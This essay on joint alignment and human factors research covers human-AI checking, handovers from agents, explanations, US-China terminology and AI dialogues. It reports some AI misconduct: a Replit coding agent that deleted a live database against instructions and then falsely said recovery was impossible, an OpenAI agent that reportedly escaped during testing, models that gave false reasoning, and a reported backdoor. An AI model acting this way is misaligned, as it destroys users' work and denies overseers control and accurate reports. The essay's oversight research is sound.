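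## Which technical problems do the two fields share?

Three problems call for skills from both fields: having people and AI check AI work together, handing work back to a person when an agent gets stuck, and explaining an AI system's behaviour so that its supervisor makes better decisions. Alignment researchers can produce faults that a supervisor should notice, and human factors researchers can measure whether the supervisor has noticed them.

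### Checking AI work with people and AI together

Two imperfect checkers can be much safer than one if they miss different things. Radpour (2026) uses this point in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* to criticise safety tests that score an AI system alone. In one such test, Zhou and colleagues measured how well models spot hazards in scientific laboratories, and judged them unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70 per cent accuracy. Radpour objects that people also work in laboratories, so a hazard goes unnoticed only when both the person and the AI miss it. Radpour therefore argues that researchers should judge safety by how reliable the person and the AI are together.

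Suppose a person finds 80 per cent of hazards and an AI finds 70 per cent. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard in 6 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.3). Adding the AI therefore cuts the number of missed hazards by more than two-thirds, even though it failed the test. For a tired night-shift worker who finds only half of the hazards, Radpour calculates that the share missed falls from 50 to 15 per cent.

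Independence is a strong assumption, since a hazard that is hard for a person to see may be hard for an AI too. Let *h* be the share of hazards the person misses, *a* the share the AI misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then:

both miss = *h* × *a* + ρ × √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *a*(1 − *a*))

The first term is the independent case, and the second adds the overlap. With *h* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.3, the square root is about 0.183, which gives:

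| How the misses overlap | ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 0 | 6% |
| They are somewhat correlated | 0.3 | 11.5% |
| The AI misses everything the person misses | 0.76 | 20% |

In the last row the AI contributes nothing, because it finds only hazards that the person would have found anyway.

People who defer to the AI can do even worse. The formula treats the person's 20 per cent miss rate as fixed, but that figure describes someone working alone. A person who stops looking whenever the AI reports no hazard will miss all of the 30 per cent that the AI misses, which is more than they would miss without it. If they stop looking only half of the time, the combined miss rate is 18 per cent (0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)), just 2 percentage points lower than for the person alone.

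Radpour recognises this danger, but expects the errors to stay largely uncorrelated as long as the AI only advises. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, where complementarity means combining human and AI judgements to do better than either alone. They found that the advice made the errors overlap more, and conclude that having a person in the loop does not guarantee a good decision. Like Xu Wei and Gao Zaifeng, they cite Hollnagel and Woods on joint cognitive systems, but they cite none of the Zhejiang group's papers.

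The researchers collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets that both people and models found hard. Examples include whether an AI assistant was lying and whether a household robot should refuse a task. 416 paid raters gave 35,613 answers. Some worked alone, some chose among three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and some worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had often already filled in. Three raters answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer as the human answer.

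Raters working alone were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. They often failed on different questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent. On one set of robot tasks, for example, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

Even so, the person and the model were both wrong on 22 per cent of the questions, compared with the 13 per cent that independent errors would produce. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors. In Radpour's example, that correlation would leave 13.5 per cent of hazards unseen instead of 6 per cent. The two models' errors were more strongly correlated, at 0.60, so a person was still a more useful second checker than another model.

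AI assistance then prevented many of the useful corrections. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters working alone were right 36.7 per cent of the time, but those with Sonnet's suggestions were right only 20.6 per cent. With Gemini's help, the corresponding figure fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Average accuracy did not show this loss because assisted raters did better on questions the model got right, so their average hardly changed.

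The researchers also tried to predict which answer to trust, mostly from how confident the person and the model were. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures. The best rule for each combination was still, on average, 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the two sources alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, combining judgements gained only 0.4 points over AI alone.

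These results may not carry over to professional supervisors because the raters were members of the public. It is also unclear from the records whether the researchers assigned raters to conditions at random. The models were well behind the strongest ones available by the end of 2026. Shi and colleagues left out tests on which models were already nearly perfect, so people may have less to correct when they check the best models.

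*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports more hopeful results from fact-checking at Google DeepMind. People relied too much on an AI assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but relied on it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Choosing between human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence also worked better than using either alone, so combining judgements can work on some tasks.

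Human factors researchers bring to this problem decades of work on why people over-rely on automation and how to measure it. Alignment researchers bring tasks with known answers in which a model deceives or sabotages. In a joint experiment, they could randomly assign trained operators to see the AI's verdict first, to record their own judgement first, or to see only the evidence. The researchers would then measure how often each group catches faults the AI missed, and how strongly the operators' misses correlate with the AI's.

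The faults should also be much rarer than in Shi and colleagues' experiment, where Sonnet was wrong on about a third of the questions, often enough to keep people alert.

### Handing work back to a person

An agent that works alone for hours will sometimes meet a case it cannot handle. Human factors researchers know a similar problem from automated driving, when a car asks its driver to take over. People usually have more time to take over from an agent than from a car, but they also have more to catch up on.

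Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, ask when the handover should happen. They start from the observation that an agent's errors tend to come in clusters. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and then base its next step on the misleading result. They describe this with a Hawkes process, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors:

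current error rate = baseline rate + fading effects of past errors

Suppose the baseline is 0.1 errors an hour and each error raises the rate by 0.4, an increase that halves every hour. Just after one error, the rate is 0.5. If a second error follows an hour later, the rate rises to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7, seven times the baseline. A supervisor who looked only at the current state of the work could miss this increase.

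In recorded sessions of coding agents, a model that took past errors into account predicted new ones better than a model that did not, although the test sessions contained only 52 errors. Yan and colleagues then trained a system to decide when a person should take over, how much to check and when to hand control back. It did better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout, but only in simulations. These assume that the supervisor sees errors promptly and that the penalty for a handover is known. Human factors researchers could measure how long people take to notice an error and understand the situation well enough to take over.

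Several proposals cover what a person taking over from an AI agent should receive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the original task word for word, the progress so far, the reason for stopping, the saved state of the work and suggested next steps. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes a second agent that watches the first, predicts its failure and explains it to the person.

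*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent decline a task and give a reason, such as conflicting evidence or a lack of authority. If an agent declines too often, its developers may need to give it better tools or clearer rules. The agent can also ask a quick question and proceed with a default answer if nobody replies in time, but as with a short veto window, silence may only mean that the person is busy.

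Passing on information doesn't ensure that the recipient understands it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) examines products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that transfer customers from an AI agent to a human agent. The products give the human agent the conversation or a summary of it, but there is no sign that they test whether the human agent has understood it.

The information an AI system gives a person taking over from it may also be false. Yan and colleagues describe how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, despite instructions restricting changes, and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Anyone who took over and believed that report might have given up on the data.

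Endsley's method of measuring situation awareness, in which researchers freeze a simulation without warning and ask people what is happening, would work well for testing how well people understand a task they take over from an AI agent. If the agent were restarted from the same point each time, a hundred people could each take over the same failed task. Some would get the agent's own summary, some a summary by a separate agent, and some only the log. A few of the summaries would contain a false statement.

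The joint experiment would measure how soon people take a correct step, whether they know which actions are irreversible, and whether they spot the false statement. It should also count the cases in which the agent should have stopped but continued, since even an excellent summary is useless if the agent never hands over.

### Explanations that improve decisions

A supervisor who receives an explanation may become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that browses the web and lists each step it takes. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used it for several tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants found the lists of steps long and repetitive.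 In the paper's later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy, but another experiment had a similar result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence but made them no more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did.

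Average accuracy can also hide the harm. Suppose an agent is right 80 per cent of the time, and its supervisor accepts 90 per cent of its correct actions and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. The supervisor then makes the right decision 82 per cent of the time. If a persuasive explanation raises the two acceptance rates to 95 and 70 per cent, the supervisor is still right 82 per cent of the time, but now accepts 14 wrong actions per 100 proposed, up from 10.

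Showing evidence without a recommendation looks more promising. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge whether an AI's answers were true. AI-written explanations made people rely on the AI more and miss errors when it recommended the wrong decision. Passages retrieved from the source document made people rely on the AI less, though they tended to rely on it too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites research in which explanations helped when they showed people how the model's reasoning differed from their own.

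Hiding an agent's process altogether would be a mistake. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a study by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its output, and the agent never completed a full task. Many different faults in a program can produce the same visible result, so people could not tell what to fix.

Alignment researchers also ask whether a model's explanation is true. Casper and Mindermann mention models that gave a logical argument for an answer they had actually taken from a hint. Human factors researchers carefully compare displays but usually assume that what a display shows is true.

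A joint experiment would therefore vary both the kind of explanation and whether it is true. It would separately measure how often supervisors accept correct actions and how often they reject wrong ones, and compare both rates with the supervisors' confidence. The best kind of explanation would help supervisors reject wrong actions when it is true and do little harm when it is false. Evidence that supervisors can check themselves probably has the best chance of doing both.

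### What Chinese and American documents agree on

Governments and companies in both countries already treat some of these topics as important. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages, including laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. The researchers went through the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of governance they concerned. Two of the researchers then independently rated how far the countries overlapped on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion.

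| Overlap | Risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting stakeholders |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, lack of interpretability, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, external audits, licensing and registration, watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on data and computing power, liability, pilot projects |

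The agreement on reliability and transparency helps with all three problems, because a supervisor needs to know how often a system fails and what it is doing. There is less agreement on interpretability, as American documents were more optimistic about it as a tool, while Chinese ones mostly described opacity as an inherent problem of AI.

Human oversight was not one of the categories, so the study doesn't measure how far the two countries agree on it. The closest topic was AI that evades human control, which was discussed much more in the American documents. That difference has probably narrowed since Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024. China's AI Safety Governance Framework first came out after that, and version 3.0 describes such behaviour in detail. President Trump has also rescinded the 2023 executive order on which much of the comparison rests.

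### Human oversight in the Singapore Consensus

Human oversight has a clearer place in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The main report lists scalable oversight as a research priority. Casper and Mindermann want researchers to make oversight reliable even when people make systematic errors, and to find ways for people and weaker, more trusted models to monitor a stronger model together. Shi and colleagues' experiment directly attempts the first goal. But the consensus also warns that developers could use better oversight to build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

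A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. Interruptibility requires that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. Legibility means that people can understand an agent's plans and choices, not just read a log of them. For human oversight, the report recommends matching human intervention to how risky and reversible an action is, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

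Chinese and American sources agree that overloaded supervisors are a problem. Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both describe approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking, and a TC260 report treats overwhelmed human oversight as a separate risk. Experience may help somewhat. Anthropic found that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupted them more often, perhaps because they had learned when to step in.

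Much of the Chinese evidence on supervision comes from driving. The consensus reasonably excludes self-driving cars because it focuses on general-purpose AI, but this leaves out experiments whose methods would transfer well to general-purpose systems. To study approval fatigue, for example, researchers could send operators an agent's requests at different rates, mix in a few dangerous ones, and track the operators' eyes to see when they stop reading the requests.

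## What blocks cooperation, and how much of it is translation?

To study approval fatigue together, a Chinese and an American laboratory would have to give operators the same instructions in two languages. This is harder than it sounds, because several of the terms they would need have standard translations that mislead. *Anquan* is one, with its double meaning, and six others cause similar trouble:

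| Chinese | Usual English | What a reader may wrongly infer | Better English |
|---|---|---|---|
| *kexin* (可信) | trustworthy, trusted, credible | People already trust the system | "trustworthy", keeping "trust" for a person's attitude (*xinren*, 信任) |
| *kekong* (可控) | controllable, manageable | The text is only about how a machine responds to commands | "under human control" |
| *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) | autonomous and controllable | An autonomous AI system obeys people | "self-reliant and under domestic control" |
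| *duiqi* (对齐) | alignment | The author means what alignment researchers mean | "alignment with", followed by whatever the author has in mind |
| *shikong* (失控) | loss of control | AI has escaped humanity for good | "out of control" for one system, "loss of human control" for the general risk |
| *xietong* (协同) | collaboration, teaming, synergy | The machine is a teammate | "coordination", unless the text gives the machine a teammate's role |

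### Checking the terms against a glossary

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University has published a glossary in both languages, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), so readers can check some of these translations. Both versions have the same 26 entries, many of them on military AI.

CISS translates *kexin* as "credibly" in a passage on how people should be able to use autonomous weapons. An English reader could take this as a point about deterrence, because strategists call a threat credible when the enemy believes it. Elsewhere CISS translates the closely related *kexinlai* (可信赖) as "trustworthy", which is clearer. "Trusted" would also be a poor choice, because it assumes that people trust the system, and human factors researchers want to find out whether they do.

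*Kekong* is translated as "controllably" in one passage on autonomous weapons and as "manageable" in another. A manageable weapon sounds like one whose risks are tolerable. CISS also calls controllability "human control", and its definition requires that people can supervise, suspend and end what the system does, and that a human bears final responsibility. An engineer might call a drone controllable if it lands whenever someone orders it to, but it would fail this definition if no human were responsible for what it did.

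In Chinese policy on chips and operating systems, *zizhu kekong* means that China can build and run the technology without depending on foreign suppliers. A Chinese model might therefore qualify even if nobody could switch it off. The 2024 glossary has no entry for the phrase, but it helps explain the confusion because it uses *zizhu* to describe autonomous weapons and *zizhu kongzhi* (自主控制, autonomous control) to mean that a machine makes its own decisions without human intervention.

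A similar English phrase, "secure and controllable", has already caused a trade dispute. In 2014, Chinese regulators wanted banks to use "secure and controllable" technology, and American business groups saw this as a way to shut out foreign suppliers. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, by CISS's deputy director (Xiao, 2026), quotes Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech in English using the same phrase. But Xi was also calling for AI to stay under human control, so readers who remember the trade dispute could misunderstand the speech.

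*Duiqi* has no entry in the 2024 glossary either. The word "alignment" does appear in the English version under reliability, as a translation of *yizhi* (一致, consistent). Chinese authors use *duiqi* more broadly than alignment researchers do. For Zhu Ao and colleagues, "moral alignment" includes correcting biased face recognition. In Chinese technology companies, *duiqi* is also office slang for getting colleagues to agree on a plan.

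*Shikong* can describe a single incident that people bring back under control. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal*'s *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) uses it for AI agents behind attacks like the one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xiao writes that in that case an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing, and an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Unlike the English "rogue", *shikong* doesn't imply that the agent meant harm. The newspaper quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who blames OpenAI's management rather than the agents.

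*Xietong* is translated as "collaborates" in CISS's definition of a weapons system, where it describes equipment working together, and as "synergistic" in the definition of autonomous control. Neither use refers to a partnership between a person and a machine. Chinese authors who mean teaming can write *zudui* (组队, forming a team), so translators shouldn't assume that a writer who uses *xietong* is taking a side in the argument between Xu Wei and Ben Shneiderman about AI teammates.

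One glossary can't establish how most Chinese authors use these terms. But if specialists translate the same word two ways within 20 pages, readers of machine-translated abstracts will probably do no better.

### Concepts without a counterpart

Some English terms have no exact Chinese counterpart, so a glossary can only describe the difference. American officers use "decision point" for a moment when they expect a commander to have to choose between courses of action. The nearest Chinese term CISS offers is *dingxia juexin* (定下决心), a commander's act of deciding after receiving an order and judging the situation. A display designer could mark a decision point on a timeline in advance, but the Chinese term refers to the act of deciding rather than an expected moment.

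"Meaningful human control" is a more serious case. The Chinese version calls it *youmudi de* (有目的的), or "purposeful", human control. CISS notes that it is not an official military term and explains it as human confirmation at critical points, such as just before a strike. But an officer who approves each strike within two seconds acts on purpose and confirms every strike, yet has no time to judge any of them. The more literal *you yiyi de* (有意义的) would be a better translation, but CISS's explanation doesn't mention how much time or information the officer has in either language.

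### Measures and citations

Researchers who use the same term may measure different things. Suppose a driving laboratory finds that people give the right stop command in 90 per cent of emergencies, and an alignment laboratory finds that a model obeys 90 per cent of stop commands. Both might call the result "90 per cent controllability", but neither result can be used to predict the other. If the failures were independent, a system with such an operator and that model would stop in 81 per cent of emergencies (0.9 × 0.9). The two fields can combine such measures as long as they treat them as measures of different things.

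Questionnaire scores are also hard to compare across languages. If drivers in Hangzhou average 5.1 on a seven-point trust scale and drivers in Ohio average 4.6, the Hangzhou drivers may trust the car more, or the Chinese items may be easier to agree with. Researchers could have bilingual drivers answer both versions to see whether the wording alone shifts the score.

The evidence that researchers in each literature ignore the other comes from individual papers, which can't show how common the problem is. Language probably isn't why Shi, Christ and colleagues cite none of the Zhejiang group's papers, since many of those are in English. It also doesn't easily explain why Gao and colleagues, who publish in English too, relied on WeChat for the o3 report.

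Counting citations could show whether the main barrier is language or discipline. If it is language, Chinese alignment papers should cite Chinese human factors research much more often than Western alignment papers do. If it is discipline, both should rarely cite it.

### The glossary project and unofficial talks

CISS's glossary grew out of unofficial talks with American experts convened by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Its most useful entries are those where CISS admits that the Chinese term is only a near match, since treating the terms as equivalent would hide the difference in meaning.

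The glossary was not written with human factors research in mind. Of the 14 members of CISS's working group, four hold or have held posts at defence universities, and most of the others work on international relations or security. CISS lists none of the 14 as a human factors researcher. The glossary's part on people and machines covers interaction, trustworthy AI and the steps from identifying a target to ending a mission, but not situation awareness or trust calibration. Adding a psychologist and an alignment researcher to the group would be an easy improvement.

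The unofficial talks cover loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks as well as "terminology clarification", according to Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026). Xiao has found that many experts on both sides have similar concerns. That is encouraging, but it may overstate the agreement, because Xiao takes part in such talks and wants more of them, and experts who see no common ground are less likely to attend.

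### What the official talks produced

Official contact has been much rarer. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then, as Xiao points out, none for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume it, and the first session took place that September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That session got officials talking but also put AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs.

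At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are otherwise nearly the same. Xinhua's Chinese text also uses the ordinary term for AI, *rengong zhineng* (人工智能). Yet the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

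In this case, the confusing term is an English one. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, so a promise about SI could cover every chatbot or only the most powerful systems. (In CISS's glossary, SI stands for swarm intelligence.)

Bessent set out more practical aims before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two countries would use the dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that two days before the meeting, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

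The meeting produced promises, which the two sides described differently:

- Xi said the countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).
- Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported.
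- Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Xinhua's account doesn't mention the military promise. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an agreed text, a threshold for alerts or an account of a separate dialogue session, though officials may have met in private. After Biden and Xi met in November 2024, by contrast, both governments said humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it has less support because only the American side has described it.

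### Obstacles other than language

Language can't explain most of the gap between alignment and human factors research, because American researchers in the two fields both write in English and still seem to have little to do with each other. Chinese alignment researchers regularly cite Western ones, so politics probably explains more of the gap between the countries than language does.

Xiao, writing mainly about preventing the misuse of AI, calls the main obstacles to official progress "less technical than political". The examples include American sanctions threats and export controls. Another is a report in a Chinese government database of a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. Xiao advises both governments to avoid new restrictions just before talks. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US tightened China's access to advanced chips,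 including those in overseas data centres. On the same day, China's foreign ministry criticised "exclusive" blocs when a reporter asked about an American pact with nine countries on AI supply chains.

Such measures don't rule out broad statements, since the leaders still made their promises, but may do more damage to research. Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and wants them to be able to talk without fearing for their future travel or their employers' reputation. Meeting online or in other countries would help with this, but a glossary wouldn't.

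Export controls affect alignment research more than human factors research, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running a driving simulator. OpenAI has also blocked its API in China since 2024, which limits alignment researchers' access to models. For many joint experiments, both laboratories could avoid this problem by running the same open-weight model, which anyone can download.

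Possible military uses are a harder problem for cooperation in human factors research. Chinese specialists in the field have long studied pilots and astronauts, and a display that helps a nurse supervise an AI triage assistant might also help an officer supervise drones. The Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which set up China's first doctoral programme in ergonomics, is on a US list of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. An American university might reasonably refuse to share a cockpit simulator with it even if the two agreed on what every technical term meant.

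Foreign readers also have trouble getting Chinese sources. In 2023 the research database CNKI cut off many foreign subscribers' access to theses and conference papers. For copyright reasons, China often restricts online access to national standards adapted from international ones. In ergonomics, foreign readers can get around this restriction by reading the originals. For example, CISS's entry on human-machine interaction lists among its sources the Chinese edition of an international standard on human-centred design. China's own AI standards have no international original, so foreign readers depend on translations like CSET's.

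Conferences divide researchers more by discipline than by country. The Chinese and American ergonomics societies both belong to the International Ergonomics Association, while alignment researchers tend to meet at machine learning conferences. Funding is probably divided the same way, since psychologists reviewing grants may not know how to judge a proposal to retrain a language model, and computer scientists may see little new in an experiment on displays. A small grant open only to teams with members from both fields would address this divide more directly than a translation project.

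### Would a perfect glossary solve the three shared problems?

A glossary would remove part of the obstacle to **checking AI work together**. Raters have to label answers as safe or unsafe, and a Chinese rater asked about *anquan* might consider political content that an American rater would ignore. Separate questions about accidents, attacks and banned content would prevent that misunderstanding. Translation would not resolve any remaining disagreement about whether an answer should be banned.

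A glossary would help least with research on **handing work back to a person**. Researchers don't need to agree on a word for control to time how long people take to stop a failing agent. They mainly need realistic failures to test, and companies may not want to share records of failures, which reveal weaknesses and customers' data. Governments may also object to sharing them if the agent has military uses.

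Language matters more for **explanations that improve decisions**, but mostly in the wording of the experimental materials. A false explanation may sound persuasive in English but clumsy in Chinese. If Chinese operators rejected it more often, researchers might wrongly conclude that the operators were more careful. Before the experiment, native speakers would have to rate both versions for clarity and persuasiveness and rewrite them until the ratings matched.

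### When vagueness helps

Precise translation can also make agreement harder. Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording that two sides can accept because each can read it in its own way. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" China's position on Taiwan. The Chinese text uses *chengren* (承认), which can mean "recognises". Neither government has given up its reading, and the relationship has lasted for decades.

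The AI dialogue's two names similarly let Trump announce talks on super intelligence and Xi announce talks on AI without adopting an American president's new term. If their officials had insisted on a shared definition first, the announcement might have taken months longer.

The promise of human involvement in military decisions probably depends on vagueness too. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves room to decide what is appropriate. The Chinese government lists five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, one of which is that nobody can stop it once it has started. The English version of CISS's glossary calls this feature "irreversibility", but an operator might be able to stop an attack halfway without being able to undo the damage. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a working off switch makes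 it acceptable. A perfect translation of both policies would make it obvious how much each government still allows.

Vague terms become dangerous when officials have to act on them. Suppose that in each country, agents escape from tests 40 times a year and four of those escapes harm outsiders. If American officials send an alert for every escape and Chinese officials only for those that cause harm, the Americans will send 40 alerts and receive four. They may conclude that China is hiding the rest. The two governments could prevent this by listing the events that both must report, such as an agent entering a computer system outside its test, even if they don't agree on the meaning of AI, SI or *shikong*.
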